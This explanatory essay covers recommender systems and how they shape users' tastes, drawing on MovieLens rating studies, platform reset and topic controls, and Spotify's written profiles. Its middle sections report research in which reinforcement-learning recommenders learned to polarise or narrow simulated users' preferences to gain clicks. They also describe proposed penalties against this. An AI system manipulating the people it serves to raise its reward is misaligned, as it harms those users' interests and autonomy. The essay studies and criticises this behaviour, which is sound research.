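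Aridor and colleagues attribute most of the extra viewing to information. In their account, members learn from a recommendation that they will probably like the film, so they expect more of it and watch it. Members did watch more of the films they expected to enjoy and felt sure about. But on average, a recommendation changed neither the rating they expected to give nor how sure they were. Only members who were unsure to begin with changed their expectations, which moved slightly towards the site's prediction.

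Even for the least certain members, the estimated shift in expected enjoyment was only about 0.05 stars. An extra star of expected enjoyment went with roughly one percentage point more viewing, so a shift of that size would explain almost none of the increase. The true shift may be larger, because the follow-up survey asked only about films that members still hadn't watched, and those whose expectations had risen a lot might already have seen the film. Recommended films may also have been in view for longer than films in the survey, which would explain some of their advantage.

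Recommendations also led people to look films up. Members opened the details page for 1.2% of the films the site only asked about and 5.7% of comparable films it recommended. Members who had opened a film's page were then surer of their expectations, and those expectations were closer to the site's prediction. A later version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), reports that recommendations influenced beliefs and viewing most among less experienced consumers.

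The experiment measured what members expected to enjoy and what they watched. A recommendation can change both without changing how much they would enjoy the film, so the results don't require anyone's taste to change. Members were also more certain about films that resembled ones they had watched, but not about films that resembled ones the site had recommended. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people learn about a kind of film by watching it rather than by seeing it on a list.

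### A stranger's opinion

The accuracy of the MovieLens guesses seems to conflict with a well-known result in psychology. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and three colleagues (2009) asked 25 undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some read a short biography of the man, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him (Hinterthuer, *Peers Know You Better Than You Do*). Those who had the other woman's opinion predicted more accurately. The same was true of 88 students who predicted how they would react to an evaluation by their peers. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the gain in accuracy at 30% to 60%.

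Participants believed the information about the event would help them more. According to Time, people still preferred their own predictions after seeing how inaccurate these were.

Collaborative filtering resembles asking the stranger's opinion, but it uses thousands of strangers whose tastes are similar to the user's. Even so, Gilbert's result may not mean that a recommender has no need to ask users what they expect to enjoy, because his participants had either a description or another person's reaction, whereas a MovieLens member usually has both. She has probably heard what critics and friends thought of the film, and rating hundreds of others has given her plenty of practice at turning a description into a rating. The women on the speed dates knew almost nothing about how a man's biography related to how much they would enjoy five minutes with him.

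One stranger's opinion of a man gives some indication of how appealing he is in general, but little of how well he suits a particular woman. For films, the average rating had a correlation of only 0.25 with the rating a member later gave. The trained recommenders did much better by matching people with similar tastes, and adding the member's own guess improved their predictions further. Chen and colleagues point out that in earlier contests where recommenders beat people, the people were predicting someone else's taste in films or jokes rather than their own.

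### Predicting a rating and predicting a change

MovieLens members predicted their ratings well, but the yogurt eaters in Kahneman and Snell's study could barely predict how their liking would change. The two results are consistent because a person can predict how much they will like something without being able to predict how that liking will change.

Suppose people's liking for a yogurt on the first day has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the change over the following week has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to where they started. If everyone forecasts that they will like it exactly as much as they do now, the correlation between forecast and final liking is

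$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

These people predict very accurately how much they will like the yogurt, but they have no idea who will come to like it more and who will get tired of it.

The MovieLens prompt asked about one film, which most members presumably watched once before rating it. Maya, the folk listener, might correctly guess that she would rate her first jazz record 2.5, but that guess would not predict the 4.7 she would give the tenth. Neither the prompt nor the analysis by Chen and colleagues tests a taste that takes repeated experience to form.

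Chen and colleagues do report some evidence of stable tastes. In 1,444 cases, a member rated the same film twice, typically three years apart. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.86 and were identical about half the time, so a taste profile from 2020 would still describe these opinions fairly well in 2023. But members didn't have to rewatch the film before rating it again, and some may have remembered their first rating, so their enjoyment on a new viewing would probably be less steady than these figures suggest.

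### Putting guesses into a profile

Asking members what they expect to enjoy could correct mistakes that selective feedback leaves in place. If Joe says he expects to give *Titanic* 4.5 stars, the system can put it on his list even though it predicted a lower rating. Members' guesses can also show that their interests have changed before their ratings do. Aridor and colleagues note that guesses can show whether someone avoids a film because they know they dislike that kind of film or because they know too little about it.

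A member's guess about a film improves the forecast for that film but doesn't seem to improve forecasts for other films much. Chen and colleagues tried replacing the current guess with the member's earlier guesses about other films, giving more weight to similar films. The earlier guesses made no detectable difference to accuracy, whereas adding the current one still reduced the error substantially. They used fairly simple summaries of the earlier guesses, and a better model might extract more from them. For now, a service that wanted this benefit for twenty films would have to ask about all twenty, and most people ignore even a single question.

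The service also can't easily predict where a question would be most useful. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict which guesses would help the most, asking about the most promising quarter of the films captured 36% of the total benefit, compared with the 25% expected from a random quarter.

Asking people what they expect to enjoy can't reveal a taste they don't know they have. The economist who disliked the idea of celeriac would have guessed a low rating for it, and a recommender that used her guess would have been even less likely to offer it. If Maya guesses 2.5 for jazz, her guess matches the fixed profile and makes the profile look more reliable.

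A service could treat low guesses differently depending on how sure the person is. Chen and colleagues found that certainty added little to the accuracy of their forecasts, but members' guesses had a correlation of 0.77 with their later ratings when they felt sure and only 0.52 when they felt unsure. An unsure two-star guess is therefore a better candidate for exploration than a confident one. To test whether such exploration is worthwhile, researchers would have to ask people for guesses, assign them some of the films they expected to dislike, and continue with similar films long enough for a taste to form.

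## Proposals to limit how far a recommender changes its users

A service that keeps showing someone westerns until they start to enjoy them has produced an induced preference shift, a change in a user's preferences that results from the recommender's choices. The viewer may be glad of the change, but the service may also gain from it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

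The second way is a particular concern with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can over a long series of actions. If the reward is clicks, a recommendation that nobody clicks on today can still increase the total reward by leading to more clicks next week.

### A recommender that learned to polarise people

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Under a rule loosely based on studies of social media, posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

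Showing this user only left-wing posts would earn about 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing posts would raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75% (an invented figure). Those eight would earn only 0.8 clicks, but the 22 left-wing posts after them would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The software found this strategy. It tested left-wing users with left-wing and centrist posts for roughly the first quarter of the series, showed them mostly right-wing posts for the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to change centrists, because the rule gave it no way to gain from doing so. It had no variable for anyone's politics and used only counts of the posts it had shown from each source and the clicks those posts had received.

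The polarising rule was built into the simulation, so the result shows that software can learn to use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people. Polarising users also earned few extra clicks, if any. A simple strategy did about as well by picking sources at random for the first ten posts and then staying with whichever had earned the most clicks per post. Even so, the software settled on polarising its simulated users each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

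### Predicting a change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company should estimate, before launching a new recommender, how it would change people. This is difficult because the company can't observe people's tastes. It has only the lists it showed them and the items they picked.

The method therefore starts by assuming a rule that connects taste to choice. If a person has the taste vector $u$, the chance that they pick item $x$ from a list is proportional to

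$$P(x \text{ in the list})\; e^{\,\beta\, x\cdot u}$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently people choose what they like best. With $\beta$ at 1, and two equally common kinds of film, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the kind that scores one point higher.

A neural network then estimates a person's taste at the next step from their history of lists and picks. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is poor. The network therefore learns how tastes change without any direct record of a person's taste.

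The company runs this process forward to forecast the effect of a new recommender. The network estimates a user's next taste, the new recommender proposes a list, and the choice rule simulates a pick. The program adds the list and the pick to the history as if they were real, then repeats these steps. Many runs give a range of possible futures. A second version estimates a person's original taste from later behaviour, because the company's existing recommender may already have changed it.

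The choice rule is the weakest part of the method. *Recommended Selves* (2026) revives the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that people's choices alone don't reveal what they prefer. Someone may watch a video only because it was eye-catching, and the rule would count this as a taste for such videos. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates were still fairly accurate with a somewhat inaccurate rule. They also found that a wrong rule made users' choices harder to predict, which a company could notice. But a person who always clicks on eye-catching videos is easy to predict, so this check would miss the mistake.

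### Deciding which changes to allow

Carroll and colleagues name two paths that a person's taste could take without much cause for concern, which they call safe shifts, and treat any large departure from them as a warning. They don't try to define a bad change. One safe path is for the person's initial taste to stay the same. The other is the natural shift, which is how the person's taste would change if the recommendations were random. Ideally, they would base the natural shift on someone who could see and take in the whole catalogue. Nobody can do that, so they use random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's steering.

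They then build both paths into training. The reward for each pick $x_t$ becomes

$$x_t\cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t\cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

where $u_t$ is the user's taste under the new recommender, $u_0$ is their initial taste and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ is the taste they would have had after random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. An item earns a high reward only if the user likes it now, would have liked it at the start, and would have liked it without the steering.

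The simulated users in the test moved towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices more predictable than others. The table gives the average total value of a user's picks, judged by each of the three tastes.

| Recommender | Current taste | Initial taste | Taste after random lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next pick only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
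| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next pick only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender earned the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region. The items users ended up choosing had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe paths but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a company might disagree. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is not independent evidence that the penalty works, because they were trained on that sum.

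These figures come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. When the researchers trained the long-run recommenders on the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalised version did nearly as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52. The unpenalised version had a true sum of 3.36, but the network estimated it at 7.17. A company using this method would have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated the harm from the worse one. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they write that nobody has yet measured how often it happens in practice.

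### When a penalty protects a narrow taste

The penalty can stop a recommender from following a change in the user's taste, even one it didn't cause. Maya, the folk listener, gets 4.0 points from folk, and jazz would rise from 2.5 to 4.7 with practice. Suppose she has reached 4.7, and that random recommendations would have brought her there too. A jazz record then earns 4.7 + 2.5 + 4.7 = 11.9, while a folk record earns three times 4.0, or 12. The recommender keeps playing folk even though she now prefers jazz, and it would do the same if a friend had introduced her to jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to systems that rely on an old model of the user, because someone who becomes interested in politics independently would still see little about it.

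Carroll and colleagues accept that a recommender should not try to keep people's tastes fixed, and they call the initial taste a very crude baseline. They use the natural shift as the baseline instead, so a change that would have happened anyway is not penalized. If the reward leaves out the initial taste, jazz beats folk by 9.4 to 8.0. Jazz still wins as long as random lists would have raised Maya's enjoyment of it above 3.3, which takes three jazz records. But if one random song in fifty is jazz, she would have to hear about 150 songs to reach three. The natural baseline therefore allows much more change toward common kinds of music than toward the rare kinds that a person is least likely to find alone.

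Random lists can change users too. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely. In some of the models of changing taste, random recommendations pull everyone's tastes towards the middle of the catalogue.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They usually prefer the first, since good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people. They tried to remove the incentive by rotating several recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in very simple tests but not in their simulation of a news service.

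*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for preference change. At each step, the system compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under a baseline. The budget limits both the total of these gaps over a set period and the shift in any single step. If Maya's taste for jazz would have stayed at 2.5 without the service, the gaps over ten jazz records add up to 14.8 points. Her taste stops changing at the seventh record, but every later step still adds 2.2, so a lasting change uses more of the budget than a temporary one. The baseline can vary with culture and stage of life. A budget leaves room for some growth, but it restricts only the size and speed of a change, so a service could still change someone's preferences in a harmful way while staying within it.

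### Opera and gambling streams

Suppose Rosa would come to love opera if a service kept playing it to her, and Dan would come to love live broadcasts of people gambling if it kept showing them to him. Both would dislike the new thing at first. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's tastes a system should serve when it can change them. Their results suggest that no general rule would treat both Rosa and Dan well.

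In their main example, a recommender could turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, an evening of his usual music is worth 10 points to him and an evening of the new material is worth −100. Afterwards, the new material is worth 100 and the usual music −100. One evening is enough to change him in either direction.

| Plan for five evenings | Judged by the taste on each evening | Judged by the taste at the start | Judged by the taste at the end |
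|---|---|---|---|
| The new thing every time | 300 | −500 | 500 |
| The usual music every time | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over the long run in effect uses the first column of scores, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. It would change both listeners, as would one that used their final tastes, while one that used their initial tastes would change neither. If Rosa should have her opera and Dan is better off without the gambling streams, each rule gives the wrong result for one of them. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by pairing the conspiracy theorist with a tired woman whose electronic personal trainer could nudge her into exercising. The two cases have identical numbers, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both.

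One could reply that the numbers omit things that matter, such as the money Dan might lose. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument depends on such omissions, but they doubt that anyone could list everything relevant and collect that information from people.

Another problem with judging by the initial taste is that it protects Dan's gambling if the service first measures his taste after he is hooked. The rule can also change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates.

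Making the system look only one step ahead does not help either. It then picks clickbait every time, although clickbait leaves people disillusioned with its later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Long-run incentives can also return by accident. Krueger and colleagues trained simulated news recommenders only to predict the next click, but then repeatedly replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. With these replacements, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further.

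The 2024 paper compares eight rules. The most cautious lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every taste the person could end up with. This rule protects Dan but keeps Rosa from opera, because five evenings of it score −500 by her initial taste. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a recommender. Researchers have taken it to mean random lists, a feed with the newest posts first, or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either invite unwanted influence or are too cautious. They still hope for acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

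### Four philosophers on acquiring a taste

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its name from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox comes to dislike the grapes because he can't get them, and he doesn't intend this change, unlike someone who deliberately learns to want what is possible. A listener whose service plays only folk might come to dislike all other music in the same way. The initial taste that a penalty protects could then be a result of that limited selection.

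L. A. Paul writes about experiences that people can't assess beforehand because they can't know what they are like until they have them. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. Such an experience can also change what a person cares about, so they can't reliably predict how much they would enjoy it. Paul suggests that they can still decide whether they want to discover who they would become. Opera is a milder case, but Rosa's first evening at the opera won't tell her what it is like to love it.

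In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally set out to acquire a value they don't yet have, although Carroll and colleagues group her with Paul as finding no rational basis for choices that change the self. One of Callard's examples is a student in a music appreciation class. If the student only wanted a good grade, she would not be trying to love music, but she can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening. In Callard's view, she acts on a partial grasp of the value and in the hope of a fuller one. The student does the work of changing herself, and the listeners who chose a genre to explore for six weeks were doing something similar. Someone whom a service steered to the same music would not be aspiring to love it.

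Richard Pettigrew proposes that people choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. If Rosa gives her initial taste a weight of $w$ and her later taste the rest, opera comes out ahead when

$$-500w + 500(1-w) \;>\; 50w - 500(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < 0.65$$

Dan's threshold is the same as Rosa's, so his answer can differ from hers only if his weights do. He might give his present taste a weight of 0.9 because he distrusts the gambler he could become. Carroll and colleagues see progress in this approach, but they worry that people who reassess their weights at every decision would make inconsistent plans. For example, after a month of watching gambling streams, Dan might give much more weight to the gambler's taste.

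### Telling growth from manipulation

A service could lead people towards a distant taste only if they ask it to. Rosa's case looks better if she asked for opera, but Dan might ask for gambling streams too, perhaps on an evening when he is bored and short of money. The rule would also block changes that people welcome only afterwards, since the economist who expected to dislike celeriac probably wouldn't have asked for it. And if Paul is right, someone who consents to a transforming experience can't fully know what they are agreeing to.

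Secrecy is another possible sign of manipulation. *Recommended Selves* draws on a view of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and argues that such influence steers people in ways they can't endorse on reflection. A service could remove the secrecy by telling Rosa that it plans to play her a little more opera each week. But disclosure doesn't remove a person's vulnerability, so Dan may know exactly what a gambling channel is doing and watch it anyway. A company also can't disclose what it doesn't know. Nobody programmed the polarising strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans observed, so a company that hadn't studied its software's behaviour wouldn't have known about it.

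Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that users in their model who consume less to limit a recommender's influence can sometimes end up better off than passive users. Whether a person can undo a change is a poor guide to whether the change was good. Dan may lose interest in gambling after he has lost his savings, and Maya would be unlikely to count it as damage if she never again heard a jazz solo as noise.

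The remaining test is whether the person approves afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Leading Dan to love gambling streams would pass this test, since he approves once he loves them. Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce the judgement that excuses it, and suggests that people should approve both before and after the change. By approval he means a person's overall view, which gives some weight to their other selves, rather than what they would enjoy tonight. If Rosa finds opera dull but would like to come to love it, she approves both times, while Dan, who has no wish to become a gambler, approves only afterwards.

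Pettigrew's test distinguishes the two listeners when their scores don't, but it can also fail. Dan might already admire high-stakes gamblers and approve in advance, and Rosa might have no interest in opera until she loves it. A service would also have to ask people directly. *Recommended Selves* argues that clicks are a poor guide to second-order desires (desires about what to desire). Someone can watch gambling streams every night while wishing they didn't want to. The answer could also depend on when the service asks. Dan may approve at midnight during a stream and regret it the next morning, and Pettigrew's test doesn't settle which answer should count.

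## Profiles that users can read, edit or reset

Dan could tell the service that he doesn't want gambling streams, if it gave him a way to do so and acted on his request. Large platforms have recently added controls that let users wipe their recommendations, reject a topic, or read and change a summary of their tastes.

A profile can fail someone in several ways. It may be out of date, as when a reader's history is mostly spy thrillers but she now reads science fiction. It may have been wrong from the start, as when the system underestimates Joe's liking for *Titanic*, so it never shows him the film. Or it may correctly describe Maya's current taste for folk but still keep her from hearing the jazz she would come to love.

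### What a reset erases

In March 2023, TikTok introduced a reset for its For You feed, the stream of personalised videos that opens with the app. Until then, according to Gizmodo (2023), the "Not interested" button was the only direct way to tell the system to stop showing a certain style of video. Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, said that after a reset people see videos as if they had just signed up, and the system starts again from their new behaviour.

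Instagram began testing its own reset in November 2024. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) describes it as a way to clear recommendations from the main feed, Reels (short videos) and the Explore page. Morris (2024), in *Instagram feed filled with junk?*, says someone might want this because the app may show things they lost interest in long ago, or because its guesses about their interests may be wrong.

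| | TikTok's refresh | Instagram's reset |
|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh | Recommendations in For You | Recommendations in Explore, Reels and Feed |
| Stays | Followed accounts, the Following feed, existing settings, profile and inbox | Followed accounts, unless the user removes them, and interest data for choosing adverts |

The entry about adverts comes from Social Media Today, a trade news site. In July 2026, Meta began to introduce a separate setting for the information that other businesses send it about people. According to Engadget's *How to limit Instagram from using your data for AI and ads*, the setting lets people choose whether Meta can use that information to personalise adverts, the feed and answers from its AI. It doesn't stop businesses from sending the information, or Meta from using what people do inside Instagram.

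TikTok's reset also seems to leave the underlying records in place. Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies recommenders, told the Mozilla Foundation in 2023 that the reset deletes nothing from TikTok's servers. He said the app offers new topics for a while and then returns to the old ones, but he gave no measurements. A complaint against TikTok by the North Carolina Department of Justice (2024) alleges that the reset and other features don't work as represented.

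If a reset works as described, it suits the reader who has moved on from thrillers. But it discards useful evidence along with outdated evidence, and Koren found that old records in the Netflix ratings still improved predictions. A reset also can't fix mistakes in how the system interprets behaviour. Someone who lingers on eye-catching videos without valuing them will soon have the same profile again. After a reset, Maya hears popular songs for a short period, which may include some jazz. If she skips the first jazz record because it's only a 2.5, the new profile will steer her away from jazz just as the old one did.

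### Telling TikTok to stop

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly TikTok builds a profile and how well users can undo it. They ran fake accounts on simulated phones. Accounts with an assigned topic searched for it, watched the first 25 results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching anything on the topic and skipping the rest. The cooking and sports betting accounts each got 89 videos on their topic among those 200, and the fitness account got 76. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos and three each on fitness and betting.

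The researchers then needed accounts that shared a history but behaved differently from that point on. To create them, they sent TikTok's servers a copy of one account's viewing record from several new accounts. In a first test with cooking, two accounts followed each course of action.

| Response to cooking videos | Share of the feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
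| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

With the button, cooking videos fell to about the level an account with no profile would get. Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping with the button five times for each of three topics. The button reduced the topic more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, even though the accounts using it watched each video before rejecting it. The other five runs showed no clear difference.

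After showing disinterest in a topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it, and the researchers compared them with accounts that kept rejecting it. The topic came back significantly more strongly in 11 of 15 runs where the account had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 where it had used the button. Sports betting returned least often, in 2 of 5 runs after skipping and 1 of 5 after using the button.

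Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which suggests that TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, but the system may have learned it again from scratch. A new account that started watching every cooking video would also get more of them, and the last stage of the experiment had no such account for comparison. Whether the return of the videos is a fault depends on the person. A man who gave up cooking videos and now wants them back would be pleased, but Dan, who rejected betting videos for a month and then watched them on a few bad evenings, would be shown more of them despite his request.

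The fake accounts were also more persistent than most people and never took up a new interest that could have displaced the old one. The researchers accept that real users may find the button disappointing even if it has a measurable effect.

"Not interested" works only on videos that the system has chosen to show, so Joe can't use it to report that he'd enjoy *Titanic*.

### Instagram's list of topics

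A control that displays the profile lets people correct it without waiting for a bad recommendation. Instagram began a limited test of one such control, Your Algorithm, in October 2025. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced its US launch, for Reels only, on 10 December. Instagram later released the feature worldwide in English, then extended it to Explore on 15 April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June.

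Instagram users can tap an icon to see an AI-written summary of their inferred interests. They can type in topics to see more or less of, and a change made in one part of the app applies throughout. Some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change that interest. TikTok has a similar tool, Manage Topics, but Search Engine Land reports that it offers everyone the same generic categories, such as travel, while Instagram bases each person's list on their recent activity.

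Facebook introduced its own version in October 2026. It has a page for managing topics, and Meta may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post as interesting or not. The person can reply in their own words. A large language model interprets the reply, and Meta says the recommendations change within the same session. Free text lets people explain things that a list of topics can't express, such as that they liked football only during the World Cup, or that their nephew had borrowed the phone. Meta says it combines these requests with what it has inferred from behaviour, but its announcement includes no test of how well this works.

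These lists help most when they include an interest the person doesn't have, or no longer has, because the person can see the topic and remove it. A missing interest is harder to spot. Joe would have to notice that romance isn't on the list and think of adding it. He'd have little reason to do so if he agrees with the system's low rating of the genre.

Maya can add jazz if she has decided she'd like to get into it, which no reset or "Not interested" button lets her do. What she sees next depends on how long the system keeps weighing her request against her behaviour. If she skips four of the first five jazz clips, a system that relies mostly on behaviour will soon stop showing them. Instagram doesn't explain how it weighs requests against behaviour.

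The companies' announcements also don't say how many people use these controls, and there is little evidence from other sources. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such features are rarely used because they work poorly or are awkward. TikTok's "Not interested" button, for example, sits in the Share menu or appears after a long press on the video. In a lawsuit against TikTok, Massachusetts alleges, citing the company's own data, that young users rarely change their default settings, though the passage is about notifications. Most MovieLens users ignored the requests for guesses, even though they were film enthusiasts.

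Social Media Today (2026) predicts that people won't use Your Algorithm because they want convenience, and suggests that Meta may be counting on this. It offers no data on use. The article also quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who argues that people lost a real means of control when recommendations displaced posts from accounts they had chosen to follow: "The conversation with the system became one-sided." Both could be right, since a person may resent having no say and still not open a settings page. If people never look at their profiles, the profiles will be only as accurate as the system's guesses.

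### A listener's taste in plain language

Instagram's summary is a list of topics. A fuller profile can describe a person's taste in sentences, which a language model can use to choose or explain recommendations. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that its authors, all at Spotify, built and released to millions of Spotify users.

A vector of 120 numbers may predict a listener's next song very well, but the listener can't read it or correct a mistake in it. Spotify's software therefore also writes a profile in four parts:

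- Music Taste covers lasting musical preferences, with representative examples.
- Podcast Taste covers favourite topics, formats and shows.
- Audiobook Taste covers genres, authors and listening habits.
- Listening Rhythms covers when the person listens, and to what.

The language model writes the profile from summaries of the user's listening history over several spans of time, not from the full history. The summaries include artists, tracks, genres, podcasts, audiobooks, follows and things the user has hidden. They also show how much the person explores rather than repeats, and how their listening varies over the week. The model's instructions are to prioritize recent evidence while keeping durable preferences, and to avoid guessing at sensitive matters. Someone who listened to folk for years and has played mostly metal since June should in principle get a profile that mentions both and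 treats metal as the current interest.

Users can't rewrite the profile directly, but they can add a note, such as "more jazz", which Spotify checks for relevance and safety. The system keeps notes separate from observed behaviour so the model can distinguish what a person asked for from what they played. The system stores each profile and takes the note into account when it writes the next one.

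#### How well the written profile predicts

Fazelnia and colleagues compared the written profile with Spotify's usual vector, which comes from behaviour alone. In one test, a model ranked tracks that each person might play in future. Its score was the mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right track comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on. A second test measured how much each kind of profile improved the ranking of search results over using no information about the user.

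| Information about the user | Future tracks (mean reciprocal rank) | Improvement in search ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vector | 0.956 | 1.7% |
| Written profile | 0.937 | 0.9% |
| Both | 0.962 | 2.2% |

The written profile predicts less well than the vector when each is used alone, and adding it to the vector helps only a little. Only about 30% of users got better predictions than with the vector alone. So the main reason to have a written profile is that people can read and steer it.

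The profile contains information about the individual. When a language model had to pick out the one track of five that a person later played, it scored 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with that person's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. Random guessing would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 5, or about 0.46, so the stranger's profile removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing. An inaccurate profile can therefore be worse than none, at least when a language model relies on it this heavily.

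#### Requests that work and requests that backfire

The researchers tested steering by adding requests to existing profiles and checking how the recommendations changed. Across eight genres and moods, a request for more of one raised its share of the top 20 tracks from 56% to 74%. Adding the request to the end of the profile worked better than having a model rewrite the whole text. Requests for a situation, such as music for falling asleep, changed the recommendations even more.

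"No electronic music", however, produced more electronic music. The system turns the text into a vector and looks for tracks whose vectors point in a similar direction, but the vector mostly captures which subjects the text mentions. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first number stands for electronic music and the second for folk, so a folk fan has the vector (0, 1). An electronic track at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0 to the fan's vector. If the words "no electronic music" add 0.3 to the first number because they mention the genre, the fan's vector becomes (0.3, 1) and the similarity rises to about 0.29. Fazelnia and colleagues conclude that a service needs a separate step to interpret refusals, such as a filter that removes the genre.

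This is a serious weakness for anyone whose profile is out of date, since people who have stopped liking something will ask for less of it. The experiment also measured only which tracks the system ranked highest. Nobody listened to the tracks, so the experiment can't show whether people would like them.

The researchers also did not test whether the profile follows a real change in taste. They rewrote profiles after three and seven days, and the new versions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the old ones. But around 95% of the input was also the same, so the test shows only that the software writes consistently. If a listener had switched from folk to metal, a similarity of 0.95 would be a bad result, because the profile should have changed.

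A note asking for "more jazz" could bring Maya the records that a fixed profile withholds. If she then skipped some of them, the behavioural summary would record the skips as evidence against jazz, contradicting her note. The paper acknowledges that conflicts between what people ask for and what they do need an explicit policy. For Maya, a sensible policy might let the note outweigh the first ten skips.

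#### Keeping a passing interest in its place

A profile can also go wrong when the system applies a taste from one situation to all of them. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) presents a feed for the social network Bluesky in which users see separate groups of interests as points on a map. Moving the cursor towards a point adds more of that interest to the feed, and a slider sets how much the person's general taste counts.

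Five researchers who study how people use computers each tried the map for 15 minutes. One said that a niche interest they had briefly browsed kept coming back in unrelated sessions. Another suggested that a like or click should update only the interests active at that moment, so that watching betting videos in the evening wouldn't change what Dan sees at breakfast. A user with a definite goal had little use for the map and could barely tell nearby positions apart. Because the study had so few participants, all of them experts, it is more useful for ideas than as evidence.

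### Assistants that recommend from memory

AI assistants can keep written notes about their users and draw on them to recommend books, films or restaurants. Designers have to decide what happens to an old note when a new one seems to contradict it. An assistant that overwrites the old note each time loses evidence of lasting tastes, but if it never revises its notes, one from three years ago may count as much as one from yesterday.

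*AtomRec* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps many small dated notes about a user instead of one summary. The paper gives the example of someone who moves from the space exploration of *Interstellar* to the survival story of *The Martian* and then to the cyberpunk of *Neuromancer*. A summary such as "likes science fiction" covers all three but doesn't show how the person's interests changed. A language model links each new note to related old ones and may revise the old notes' keywords and descriptions, but not their dates. To make a recommendation, AtomRec gathers the relevant notes and follows the links between them.

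The tests used existing records of books, films and businesses. Each system ranked ten candidates, including the one the person went on to choose. For Amazon books, AtomRec put that item in its top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for MemRec, the best earlier system with a memory. Kang and McAuley's sequence model did so 28.3% of the time. Choosing three of the ten at random would give 30%, so its result is weak evidence about ordinary recommenders. Each test also included a written request, which the language models could read but the older model was probably not built to use.

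To see how well these systems cope with change, Hu and colleagues split each person's history into an early and a late part, averaged the item vectors in each, and computed

$$d_u = 1 - \cos(\bar{e}_u^{\text{early}}, \bar{e}_u^{\text{late}})$$

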